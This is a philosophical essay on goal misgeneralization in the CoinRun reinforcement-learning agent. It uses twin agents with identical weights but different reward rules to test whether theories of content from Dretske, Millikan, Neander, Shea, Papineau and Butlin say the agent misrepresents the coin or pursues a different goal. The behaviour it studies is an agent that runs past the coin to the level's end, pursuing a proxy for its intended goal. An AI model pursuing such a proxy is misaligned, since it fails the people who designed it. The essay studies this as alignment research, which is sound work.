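*w*₁ = *U*(*w*₀, *o*, *a*, *r*),

where *o* stands for the screens the agent saw, *a* for its actions and *r* for its rewards, including when episodes ended. The shared seed gives both agents the same *w*₀, the same levels and the same random choices, so they see the same screens and take the same actions. Because the rules pay out identically, *r* is the same too, and so is *w*₁. The same reasoning applies to the next batch and every later one, and training ends with two agents whose weights are identical. The reward rule itself never appears in the formula. It affects the weights only through the rewards it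 produces.

For the agents to be exact twins, the two rules have to give the same rewards for everything the agents did in training, including their failed attempts. The non-distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which the best policy for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, are not enough. Suppose Ben had also given a small reward for every step to the right. The best policy might have been the same, but his agent would have received different rewards during training and probably ended up with different weights.

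Now Ada and Ben each test their agent on a level with the coin halfway along. Both agents run past the coin to the end wall, and their runs are identical frame by frame until they arrive. Ben's agent then earns 10 and its episode ends, while Ada's earns nothing and keeps jumping against the wall. Ada reports goal misgeneralization, and she is right by the definitions of both Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, provided her agent is capable of fetching coins. Ben reports that his agent works in levels it was never trained on.

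Whether an agent has misgeneralized therefore depends partly on facts outside the agent, just as whether a poppy is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. A researcher who knew every weight in the twins' networks and every calculation they performed could not tell which of them had misgeneralized without learning what Ada and Ben wanted or which rules they wrote. If Ada gave her agent to Ben, it would count as a success, even though its weights hadn't changed.

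This doesn't make the failure less serious. Weeds can ruin a crop, and an agent that runs past every coin is useless to Ada. But we can't infer from her verdict that anything is wrong inside her agent, since an internally identical agent is a success for Ben.

### What the twins' goals are about

Suppose first that what a goal state is about depends only on what is inside the agent, so that the twins' goal states have the same content. If both are about the coin, then both agents went wrong when they ran past it, even the one Ben is pleased with. If both are about the end of the level, then neither agent made an error in pursuing its goal, not even the one Ada calls a failure. Either both twins pursued their goals correctly or neither did, although their designers judge them differently.

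But identical things can differ in what they represent. Two surveyors working in villages with the same layout could draw identical maps, yet each map would represent the village its maker surveyed. If a flood then destroyed the bridge in one village, only that village's map would be out of date. If agents are like maps in this way, Ada's agent might have a goal about coins and be mistaken, while Ben's has a goal about the end of the level and is not mistaken.

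Anyone who takes this view has to say which difference between the twins gives their goals different contents. Ada and Ben received the same rewards at the same moments, but touching the coin triggered Ada's rewards and reaching the spot triggered Ben's. The designers' intentions also differed. Whether either difference matters depends on the theory of content.

Representations of reward are a special case. In the test level, the critic in each twin's network would presumably predict a high reward near the end wall, as the critic of Langosco and colleagues did. Ben's critic would be right and Ada's wrong, because Ben and Ada reward different things. The twins' estimates need not differ in content, since both could be estimates of the reward to come.

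The same could happen to an agent's beliefs. Michael Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test competing hypotheses about which events in the world lead to reward, since they would otherwise fail at certain tasks. The actual CoinRun agent has no memory, so it can't compare hypotheses as it plays. But suppose the twins could, and that each wanted reward and had concluded in training that it came from reaching the end wall. Ben's agent would be right, but Ada's would have a false belief, which would count as a misrepresentation because it sends the agent past the coin. Even so, the goal of Ada's agent would be reward, not coins, so neither of the original readings would describe it correctly.

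## Theories that fix content by training history

The twin agents have identical weights, so if their goals are about different things, something other than the weights must explain the difference. Several philosophers hold that what a state is about depends on its history, especially the past successes that explain why the creature still has it. They disagree about which part of the history matters, and their theories imply opposite conclusions about the CoinRun agent.

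Most of these theories deal mainly with perceptions and beliefs. To apply them, suppose the CoinRun network contains a *target signal*, an internal state that switches on in response to something on the screen and makes the agent head for it. Such a signal is partly like a belief about where the target is and partly like a desire to go there. (The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations.) When the signal sends the agent to a bare wall at the end of the level, it is false if it means "the coin is there" but true if it means "the end of the level is there". The agent may have no such signal and may just move right whatever is on the screen, in which case these theories don't apply.

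### The crude causal theory

On the crude causal theory, a state means whatever causes it, which is why Joan's "cat" state could not be wrong about the fox. In training, the target signal switched on only when there was a coin at the end of the level, but in the test it also switched on at a bare wall. So on this theory it always meant something like "coin by the wall or bare wall" rather than "coin", and it could not be wrong on any test level.

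The bare wall raises the same disjunction problem as the fox. Peter Godfrey-Smith remarked in *Misinformation* (1989) that this had been the most persistent problem for theories based on correlation.

Counting only reliable causes would exclude Joan's fox as a fluke, but it wouldn't exclude mistakes that people make reliably. In *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins considers someone who systematically takes shrews for mice. Shrews reliably cause this person's "mouse" state, so under this rule the state would mean "mouse or shrew". The CoinRun agent also ran reliably to bare walls.

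Another proposal is that a state means whatever would cause it under ideal conditions. It is difficult to say which conditions are ideal without defining them as the ones in which no mistakes occur. In 1981 Fred Dretske suggested that they are the conditions in which the creature learned to use the state. During learning, the state occurs only when the thing it represents is present. The creature comes to rely on the state and can make mistakes later, when conditions are worse. This proposal suits a trained agent well because its learning period has a definite end. In every training level the target signal went with a coin, so we could take "coin" as the signal's content and count its response to the bare wall as an error.

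But the signal correlated as perfectly with the end of the level as with the coin. Cummins also asks what would have happened if training had included a misleading case. If one training level had lacked a coin at the end, the agent would presumably have run there anyway. The signal correlated perfectly with the coin because the designers put a coin at the end of every training level, so the correlation doesn't show that the agent could tell a coin from a bare wall.

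Researchers who look for correlations inside trained networks have the same problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses evidence that large networks trained on different data come to organize their inputs in similar ways. It argues that this similarity can't establish what any state represents, because correlation doesn't separate a state's content from its errors.

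### Training as a source of functions

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on functions. Most of its supporters define a thing's function as whatever selection favoured it for doing. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped ancestral animals to survive, which explains why animals have hearts. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but this is not its function because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts. A heart that stops pumping blood still has the function of pumping it. Similarly, if a state can have the function of representing something, it can also fail to perform that function, and the failure is a misrepresentation.

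Some writers treat training as similar enough to natural selection to give the parts of a network functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the function of a network's weights depends on their role in reducing the loss, which measures how badly the network does in training. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about how to find out what parts of a network represent, considers a state that usually responds to horses but sometimes responds to a cow at night. Someone who looked only at correlations would conclude that it represents both. The dialogue suggests asking instead what training optimized the state to do. If training optimized it to respond to horses, the response to the cow is an error.

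One reader of the dialogue doubted that training optimizes individual parts. A network could recognize horses perfectly even if each component responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as it had enough components and combined them correctly. The rewards in CoinRun likewise depended on what the whole agent did. Perhaps only the whole agent has a function. If so, a historical theory must also explain how what the agent achieved determines what its parts represent.

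### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

Dretske's later work combined functions with correlation. He held that a state *indicates* something only if, given suitable background conditions, that thing is certain to be present whenever the state occurs. A state therefore can't indicate falsely, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. For example, a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so if someone fills the tank with water, the gauge misrepresents it as full of fuel.

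Dretske's best-known example is a type of marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets, which align it with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim north along it move down towards the sediment. This keeps them alive, because oxygen is poisonous to them and the sediment contains little of it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into the oxygen-rich water, where they die. A bacterium moved from the southern hemisphere to the North Atlantic would also swim up and die, because its magnets point the other way.

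Dretske realized that whether the bacteria have made a mistake depends on how we describe the function of their magnets. On what Cummins calls the "liberal" description, the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, so the bar magnet causes a misrepresentation. On the "conservative" description, their function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, which they do correctly even while the bacteria swim to their deaths. The history of selection fits both descriptions, since the magnets helped the bacteria find oxygen-free water by following the field.

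When the coin is moved, the CoinRun agent is like a bacterium moved to the other hemisphere. It still heads for the end of the level, which no longer leads it to the coin.

Dretske thought that only a more complex creature could clearly misrepresent. Suppose a bacterium has a temperature sensor as well as a magnetic one, which helps because surface water is warmer, and an internal switch that changes the bacterium's direction in response to either sensor. Because either sensor can trigger the switch alone, the switch correlates reliably with the direction of oxygen-free water but not with the magnetic field or the temperature. It could still be said to indicate "a change in the field or in the temperature", unless the creature can keep learning new signs of oxygen-free water. In that case there is no fixed list of signs for the switch to indicate, and the water is all that the signs have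 in common.

By this standard, the CoinRun agent probably can't misrepresent the coin. The same signs always indicated the coin in training, and the agent's weights are fixed during the test, so it can't learn new ones. An agent that kept learning, and attached its target signal to new signs whenever the coin moved, might be able to misrepresent the coin, but it would also soon stop running past coins.

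The standard seems too strict for animals, since it would mean that an animal's inborn senses can't misrepresent anything, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. Cummins also objects that it does not solve the disjunction problem. Learning new signs may show that a state is about oxygen-free water rather than its signs, but it doesn't show whether a state is about mice or about mice and shrews, or whether it is about the coin or the end of the level. Calling the wall a sign of the coin, as the magnetic field is a sign of oxygen-free water, would assume that the coin is the target. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though parts of the failure suggest how to build a better theory.

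Dretske's 1988 theory fits reinforcement learning more closely. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the example of an animal that forms a habit of reaching to the right when it sees a light, because doing so gets it a peanut. On Dretske's theory, the state that the light produces represents whatever the light indicated that explains why the habit formed, which here is that there was a peanut on the right. In CoinRun, the agent formed a habit of running to the end of the level because there was a coin there, so on this theory the target signal represents the coin.

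### Millikan and Neander on the frog

A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at them. Usually it catches a fly, but it will snap at other small moving objects too. Whether snapping at one of those is a mistake depends on what the frog's visual state represents, and Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander disagree about that.

Millikan distinguishes the part of the frog that produces the state from the part that uses it, the *consumer*, which responds by shooting out the tongue. On her theory, the state's content is the condition that explains how the consumer did its job on the past occasions that account for frogs still having that consumer. The consumer fed ancestral frogs when there was food where the tongue went, so the state means "frog food there". A frog that snaps at an inedible speck misrepresents it as food. The past successes need not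 have been common. Very few sperm fertilize an egg, but fertilization still explains why animals produce sperm.

The theory also covers signals between animals. A returning honeybee performs a dance whose direction and length vary with the location of nectar. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. If bees that responded this way fed their hives when there was nectar at that spot, the dance means there is nectar 400 metres towards the sun.

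Some critics object that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. Ancestral frogs benefited from a fly only if it carried no infection and no crow was nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carried information about infections or crows, so its visual system could not have had the function of tracking them.

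Neander looks at how the frog produces the state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and frogs' visual systems respond to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value. Selection therefore favoured producing the state in response to small, dark, moving things, and that is what the state represents. A frog that snaps at an inedible speck has seen it correctly. Neander's theory still allows for error, because a frog with damage to a brain region called the thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs.

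Neander's theory needs a further condition, since the frog's visual system also responds to the light entering its eyes. She says that selection favoured responding to this light as a means of responding to the object that reflected it, and not the reverse, so the state represents the object.

### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to object to Millikan's theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley below at dawn. The mutation spreads solely because the kimu that have it avoid the snorf.

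Pietroski thinks that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. Millikan's theory implies that B represents the absence of snorf, because the kimu survived by being led to places without snorf, and seeing red did not itself help them survive. But a kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. Pietroski imagines planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf, and says that the kimu would eagerly join them.

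Millikan accepts that B means something like "fewer snorf this way". She distinguishes the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. Without this distinction, she argues, a tortoise couldn't think "chow this way", because it can see what something looks like but not that it is nutritious.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's verdict in another way. She thinks we attribute beliefs and desires to creatures to make sense of what they do, and that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies. A desire to see red may be reason enough (people climb hills to watch the sun rise), and scientists may attribute contents for other purposes, such as explaining how a creature's visual system works.

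Neander's theory supports Pietroski. The mechanism that produces B has never been sensitive to snorfs or their absence, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. Selection favoured it for responding to red, so on Neander's theory B represents red. Neander argues that such contents also fit vision science, in which the brain represents the surface features of things before the properties that matter for survival.

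Pietroski and Millikan can both explain why the kimu walk up to the red flag, so the case doesn't decide between them. Pietroski can say that the kimu want to see red. Millikan can say that they want to avoid snorf and that B misrepresents the flag as a safe place, which would also make their walk reasonable from their point of view. The CoinRun agent's run to the wall can be explained in two similar ways. Pietroski's stronger point is that nothing in the kimu responds to snorf. We would expect a creature that represents the absence of snorf to behave differently, at least sometimes, when it sees one.

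### Shea on learning and design

Nicholas Shea objects that Millikan's theory requires an identifiable consumer. Signals in the brain travel forwards, backwards and sideways between many areas, so it is hard to single out a part whose job is to use the representations that another part makes. Shea's own theory starts with outcomes that the whole system can produce from a range of inputs and under a range of conditions, and that some process has *stabilized*, meaning that producing the outcome in the past helps explain why the system still tends to produce it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival can each stabilize an outcome. The system's parts get their contents from the relations to the world that explain how the system produces these outcomes. Shea also allows *design functions*, which come from what someone built the system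 to do and don't require a history of stabilization.

This allows Shea's theory to cover artificial systems. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies it to language models. The paper counts an outcome of a behaviour as successful if outcomes of that kind helped, in the system's history, to create or reinforce the disposition to produce the behaviour. It then looks for such outcomes in the model's training.

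The CoinRun agent shows that "of a kind" needs careful interpretation. In each rewarded run, the agent both touched the coin and reached the end of the level. If an outcome qualifies because outcomes of that kind regularly came before the reward, both qualify. When the agent then reaches a wall with no coin, it succeeds by one standard and fails by the other. Shea's theory separates the two outcomes only if we also ask which one caused the reward.

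### Coin or wall

Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about the frog, using the deliberately unrealistic assumption that all the flies around it are small, dark, moving things and all the small, dark, moving things around it are flies. Snapping at one is then as useful as snapping at the other, so it seems arbitrary to say that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies. The designers of CoinRun made the equivalent assumption true in training by putting the coin at the end of every level.

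Millikan's theory fixes a signal's content by what explains its past successes. On each successful run, the game gave a reward because the agent touched the coin. Reaching the end of the level helped only because the coin was there, just as catching something small and dark helped a frog only if it was food. The target signal therefore means "coin there" and is false when it sends the agent to a bare wall, which supports the misrepresentation reading.

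Someone who favours the different-goal reading could reply that the coin's position was a background condition. Ancestral frogs needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but Millikan's defenders say that the frog's state doesn't represent oxygen or gravity, because they were present whether or not the state occurred. Similarly, coins were at the ends of levels throughout training. But that is a general fact about the levels, whereas "there is a coin *in this spot*" was true of only one spot in each level, and the signal had to pick out that spot for the agent to succeed. The coin's presence there was therefore more like the presence of food than like gravity.

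On Neander's theory, whether the target signal is accurate at a bare wall depends on what the network responded to. If nothing in it responds to coins, as the helper experiments of Trinh and colleagues suggest, training can't have favoured the network for responding to them. Training favoured it for producing the signal in response to the end of the level, so the signal is accurate at a bare wall, which supports the different-goal reading. Only the sensitivities that the network had matter on this theory, even though the coin, unlike the absence of snorf, was visible on the screen, and so training could have produced a network that responded to it. If the signal was instead sensitive to a coin against a wall, and training favoured it for responding to that combination, a bare wall would trigger it in error.

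The two theories may conflict less than they appear to. Neander intends hers only for the states of sensory systems. An early state of the network could represent the wall, as her theory implies, while a later state that steers the agent represents the presence of a coin, as Millikan's implies. The agent would then see the wall correctly but mistake it for the coin's location. So Neander's theory supports the different-goal reading only if the target signal is a state of a sensory system.

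Theories that fix content by past success have trouble with states that were always wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that this counts heavily against such theories, including Dretske's and Millikan's. If it turned out that nothing was coloured, our experiences of colour would misrepresent in the same way every time. A CoinRun agent could likewise mistake the wall for a coin in every training level, never notice the real coin, and collect the reward by luck. Since a coin was always there, Millikan's theory would count the target signal as correct throughout training, and the mistake would appear to begin only in the test.

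### What the twins' histories have in common

Ada's agent received rewards when it touched the coin, whereas Ben's received them when it reached the spot by the wall. On Millikan's theory, this difference gives their target signals different contents. The signal in Ada's agent means "coin there", which is false in the test level, while the signal in Ben's means "end of the level there", which is true. Dretske's 1988 theory gives the same result.

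On Neander's theory, neither agent is mistaken, provided that the networks responded to the end of the level. The twins had the same weights and saw the same screens at every stage of training, so training favoured the same sensitivities in both. Her theory is historical, but the twins share the part of the history it uses. There is also no difference between the twins if the function of their weights depends only on how those weights help reduce the loss, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests, because the training algorithm computed the same numbers for both. To distinguish the twins, a theory has to consider the events that led to those numbers.

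Even an account of these events may not separate them. Neander describes a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Each of these effects contributed to the altered form's selection, so each could count as its function. In Ada's training, the target signal led the agent to the end of the level, where it reached the coin and received a reward. If the last step fixes the signal's content, the signal means "reward there". The signal in Ben's agent, its twin, would then mean the same, but in the test Ada's would be false and Ben's true.

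Millikan avoids a similar problem with the bee dance by tying content to what is specific to each dance, which excludes general benefits such as the hive's survival. The same approach doesn't clearly exclude reward in CoinRun, because the reward's location varied from level to level just as the coin's did.

Shea's design functions would distinguish the twins directly, since Ada built her agent to collect coins and Ben built his to reach the end of the level. But this makes an agent's content depend on what someone else had in mind, as a map's content does. Ada's intention also may not extend to the target signal, because she chose the levels and the reward rule, and the training algorithm determined the rest. Someone who builds a fuel gauge, by contrast, decides what each position of the needle means. Design can also conflict with learning. If Ada had typed in Ben's rule by mistake, training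 would have stabilized reaching the wall in an agent she built to collect coins.

### Levels nobody played

Millikan's theory relies on the difference between touching a coin and reaching the end of a level when it counts Ada's agent as mistaken, but the two coincided in every training level. A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised a similar problem. Suppose that none of your ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Selection then never acted against responding to one as if it were a horse, so it is hard to see how past selection could make that response a malfunction. Similarly, nothing in training counted against running to a bare wall.

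However, a history includes the causes of past events as well as the events. Every reward that Ada's agent received came from a check for contact with the coin, so it was already true during training that reaching the wall would have earned nothing if the coin had been elsewhere. Similarly, pebbles would not have nourished ancestral frogs, and this is true even if no frog ever swallowed one. A historical theory can therefore use the reward that the rule would give on a level with the coin halfway along, even though training included no such level.

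A historical theory can use the reward rule to judge behavior on a new level only if the judgment follows from a part of the rule that produced rewards in training. Suppose Ada's program also had a line giving a reward of 20 for touching a red gem, but no training level included a gem. By the reward rule, an agent that runs past a gem in a later test has done badly. But the line about gems never produced a reward, so it doesn't help explain why the agent behaves as it does. A historical theory therefore gives us no reason to say that the agent's goal is about gems, or that the agent is mistaken when it ignores one.

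The reader who raised the problem proposed looking at future selection instead. A response to a cow at night would be a malfunction if selection was later going to act against it, for instance because a friend will point out the cow's horns. On this proposal, Ada's agent is mistaken in running to the wall if she is going to retrain it on levels with the coin in different places. If she loses interest and never retrains it, the same run is not a mistake. It is hard to believe that whether the agent is wrong now depends on what Ada does later.

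### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact physical copy of him, called "Swampman". Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends and family would not notice any difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped him, so on standard historical theories he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this very hard to accept.

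Some theorists respond by defining functions without reference to the past. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states could then have functions straight away, but this account has attracted heavy criticism.

Millikan and Neander argue instead that our intuition about Swampman is wrong. If water is H₂O, there could never have been water without H₂O, though people in 1700 could easily have supposed otherwise. They think Swampman's beliefs and desires likewise only seem possible. David Papineau grants that Swampman might have beliefs and desires, but takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what such states are in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who admits that thoughts without a history are possible has given up on using selection to explain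 what thoughts are.

Shea replies that we attribute contents to explain how a creature succeeds. When Swampman is first created, nothing yet makes some of his behaviours successes and others failures, so there is nothing for contents to explain. Once he begins to act and learn from feedback, he quickly builds a history that can give his states content. Landau and Keren think this reply is useful for AI, because on this view a system that didn't evolve can still acquire contents through learning.

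A swamp version of the CoinRun agent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of Ada's agent. An ordinary copy wouldn't be a swamp case, because its weights would be the result of her training. In the test level, the random network would run past the coin to the same wall. On Millikan's theory, Ada's agent would be making a mistake but the random network would not, because its states would not be about anything. Shea's reply helps this network less than it helps Swampman, because if the network's weights never change, it can't learn from feedback, however many levels it plays.

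The two networks behave as if the same training had shaped them both, so an engineer can predict where they will run without knowing which is which. One might therefore assign them the same contents. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online exchange, one participant accepts that the thoughts of someone like Swampman have meaning, because we can still understand them as optimized to match the world, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. Another objects that this is no longer teleosemantics, which requires that the optimization actually happened.

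## What makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another

Philosophers built most theories of content for perceptions and beliefs, but the two readings of the CoinRun agent differ over what its goal is. Schulte (2019) complains in *Naturalizing the content of desire* that philosophers who want to explain content in natural terms have largely neglected desires. On one theory, a desire is for a certain kind of effect that it has the function of producing. Most of these philosophers seem to assume that some version of this theory will turn out to be right, and Papineau has defended a detailed one.

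### Starting with desires

A person can be disposed to bring something about without desiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire gives an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and nerves then make him serve that way. He is disposed to double fault, but he doesn't want to.

Another approach uses the principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. If we knew what someone wanted, we could use this principle to work out what they believed, and vice versa. But *The Teleological Theory of Representation* compares using it to work out both at once to solving one equation with two unknowns. The CoinRun agent's behavior in training, for example, fits the principle whether the agent wanted the coin and correctly believed that it was at the end of the level,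 or wanted to reach the end of the level and correctly believed that the end was on the right.

Papineau starts by fixing the content of desires. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect it has the purpose of producing. It has that purpose if natural selection or individual learning favoured the desire, or the ability to form it, because it produced that effect. For instance, a pigeon that has learned to press a bar because food follows presses it in order to get food.

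The content of beliefs then depends on the content of desires. Beliefs have no characteristic effects, because what a belief makes someone do depends on what they want. According to Papineau's *Is Representation Rife?*, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it prompts will satisfy the desires it combines with. If someone goes to the fridge because they want ice cream, they believe it contains ice cream, even if that belief comes from an out-of-date memory.

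### From the spoon to the grandchildren

A desire for food might make you move your arm to bring a spoon to your mouth. The food then reaches your stomach, and you digest it, stay healthy, survive and reproduce. Each of these effects counts as one of the desire's functions, as with the altered haemoglobin of Neander's antelopes. Papineau calls such a series a "concertina". His theory needs a reason to call this a desire to eat rather than a desire to move your arm or have descendants.

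In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, Papineau rules out effects at both ends of the chain. The early effects depend on your beliefs. If you thought the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would make you walk to the cupboard instead of lifting the spoon. So moving your arm is not the desire's own function.

The later effects depend on other parts of the body. Papineau borrows an idea from Neander and asks which failures would show that a particular part had malfunctioned. If food reaches your stomach but you don't digest it, the fault is in your digestive system, and the psychological system that your desire activated has done its job. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, describes the *specific function* of a component as the most immediate effect it has the job of producing, at the level of analysis where we treat it as a single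 part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, although pumping also helps to deliver oxygen. The specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire fulfils that function even if the stomach malfunctions and the water does no good.

Critics doubt that this removes all the indeterminacy. Schulte calls the standard approach "deeply problematic" and proposes an alternative. One difficulty is that a desire's specific function depends on which parts of the body we count as belonging to the system it activates. Papineau says a desire for food is for food in the stomach. But muscles in the throat and gullet have to push the food down, and they can fail too. If they belong to a separate system, the desire is only for food in the mouth, and someone could satisfy it by chewing a meal and spitting it out.

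### Desires that selection could not have favoured

Some desires seem to have no history of producing what they are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Nobody's ancestors benefited from doing this, and John has never been rewarded for it. A desire to die is not new, but acting on it has never improved anyone's fitness or brought them a reward. A desire for sunny weather has no effect on the weather, and a desire to change the past can't bring about its own satisfaction.

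Papineau could reply that desires are built from concepts. Selection gives basic desires and beliefs their content, and concepts get their content from their role in those desires and beliefs. People can then recombine the concepts, as they recombine words to make new sentences. John's desire would be about burying a phone because its concepts had acquired their content in other beliefs and desires. Papineau gives a similar answer to a problem about beliefs that could never help anyone to act, such as the belief that there are no agents. But the reply needs a detailed account of how the concepts get their content, and it works only for minds whose desires have reusable parts.

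The same problem may arise for trained agents. Brown and Young's maze agents had orderly preferences among many objects they had not been trained to reach. If such an agent has separate internal states for colour and shape, we could try to explain its preference for a new object by the content those states acquired in training. If it has only one undivided response to each object, Papineau's theory gives us no obvious way to say what a preference for an unrewarded object is for. The CoinRun agent's goal does not raise this difficulty, because training rewarded some effects of its goal state, whatever that state is about.

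### The links in CoinRun

In training, the agent's goal state made it move right. This took it to the end of the level, where it touched the coin and received a reward. Papineau doesn't discuss this agent, but we can apply his method to each step in this sequence.

Receiving the reward is not the goal state's specific function. If the agent touched a coin but a fault in the game withheld the reward, the goal state would still have served its specific function, just as your desire for food has served its function if you eat a meal but fail to digest it.

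At the other end of the chain, the agent's individual steps and jumps varied with the obstacles on the screen, so we can rule them out as what it desires, just as we can with the movements of your arm. Moving right is harder to rule out because the agent had to do it in every level. Ruling it out depends on whether the agent has any state that works like a belief about where the coin is.

Suppose the agent has a state that represents where the coin is, and that the same goal state would send the agent left if it believed the coin was on the left. Then moving right and reaching the end are only means, like lifting the spoon, and touching the coin is the first effect that belongs to the goal state itself. In the test, the agent fails to satisfy its goal because it is wrong about where the coin is, so the misrepresentation reading is correct.

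Suppose instead that the agent's goal state would send it right whatever else the agent represented. Then moving right is the most immediate effect that the state produces in every case. The agent achieves this in the test, so the different-goal reading is correct, in the version that Langosco and colleagues favoured. The twin agents would both have this goal, since moving right led to rewards for both.

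The evidence favours the second possibility. The agent kept running when the coin was in plain view, and Trinh and colleagues found signs that their agent's internal features did not capture the coin at all. A permanent assumption that coins are at the ends of levels doesn't support the misrepresentation reading, because Papineau excludes the early links on the grounds that they vary with beliefs, and this assumption stays the same whatever the agent sees.

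Another of Papineau's arguments supports the same conclusion. Some philosophers have suggested that a desire is for whatever result makes us more likely to repeat the behaviour that produced it. Papineau objects in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that people often satisfy desires without reinforcing the means. He has often bought chocolate at the corner shop but has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. He thinks reinforcement is a more primitive method. A creature that relied on it entirely could benefit from the fact that X usually leads to G only by acquiring a desire for X itself. If the CoinRun agent is such a creature, training gave it a desire to move right because moving right led to coins.

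The CoinRun agent may be too simple to have a desire with a definite content. Papineau's 1998 paper argues that only creatures with interacting beliefs and desires have states with definite contents. It contrasts people with "simpletons", whose internal states each respond to a particular stimulus with a particular behaviour. Papineau knows he isn't a simpleton because he stops going to the bar at seven o'clock once he learns that it doesn't sell beer, whereas the CoinRun agent keeps jumping against the wall.

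Papineau later allowed that simple states can have contents, but only relative to the larger system we consider them part of. The CoinRun agent's goal state may have the function of moving the agent right if we consider it part of the network, or of collecting coins or rewards if we consider it part of a larger system that includes the game. His 2016 paper gives a general theory that also covers simpler creatures, but the contents of their states still depend on the specific function of the system that uses the representation.

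### Goals that come from reward

Papineau's method excludes reward from the agent's goal. Butlin (2022), however, argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning gives systems goals, and that we should describe those goals in terms of reward. He is asking which trained systems are agents, and having a function does not make something an agent. A heart, for example, has a function but no goals.

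Butlin starts from Dretske's theory, under which a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if the bird learned to peck at them partly because one of its internal states correlated with the pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier, meets the same conditions. A pattern of activity in AlexNet comes to produce the label "panda" because it correlates with pictures of pandas, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

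AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*. After each picture, the training process supplied the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. AlexNet's answer didn't affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and a next situation, and its action helps determine that situation. An action may bring no reward now but be necessary for a large one later, so the system has to learn to use the effects of its actions.

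Butlin illustrates this with *Q-learning*, which one system used to learn Atari games. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the *temporal-difference error*,

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number that determines how much later rewards count.

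Suppose an agent learns a coin game in this way. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment changes the estimate by half the error. On its first successful run, the agent jumps over a pit and then steps onto the coin. The jump earns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0. The final step earns 10 and ends the episode, so the error is 10 and the estimate for that step rises to 5. On the next run, the error for the jump is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, although the jump has still earned nothing. Further runs pass credit back to earlier moves, and the agent learns to jump because jumping makes a later reward possible.

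Langosco and colleagues used an algorithm other than Q-learning, but their critic also estimated future reward. The learning process Butlin requires doesn't have to be Q-learning, but it must be sensitive to how actions lead, through the situations they produce, to reward over a whole episode.

Both kinds of learning can give functions to features of a system, such as AlexNet's panda pattern. But only reinforcement learning lets us explain a system's outputs by what they contribute to reward over an episode. Butlin attributes the resulting goal to the whole system because that is what interacts with its surroundings. The goal is greater reward because the learning rules promote it. The formula contains *R* but has no term for coins or walls.

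On this account, both twins have reward as their goal, and Ben's agent achieves it in the test level while Ada's doesn't. Her agent's failure doesn't imply that it misrepresents anything, because Butlin's goals are standards of success, and a system can fall short of such a standard without representing it, as a failing heart does.

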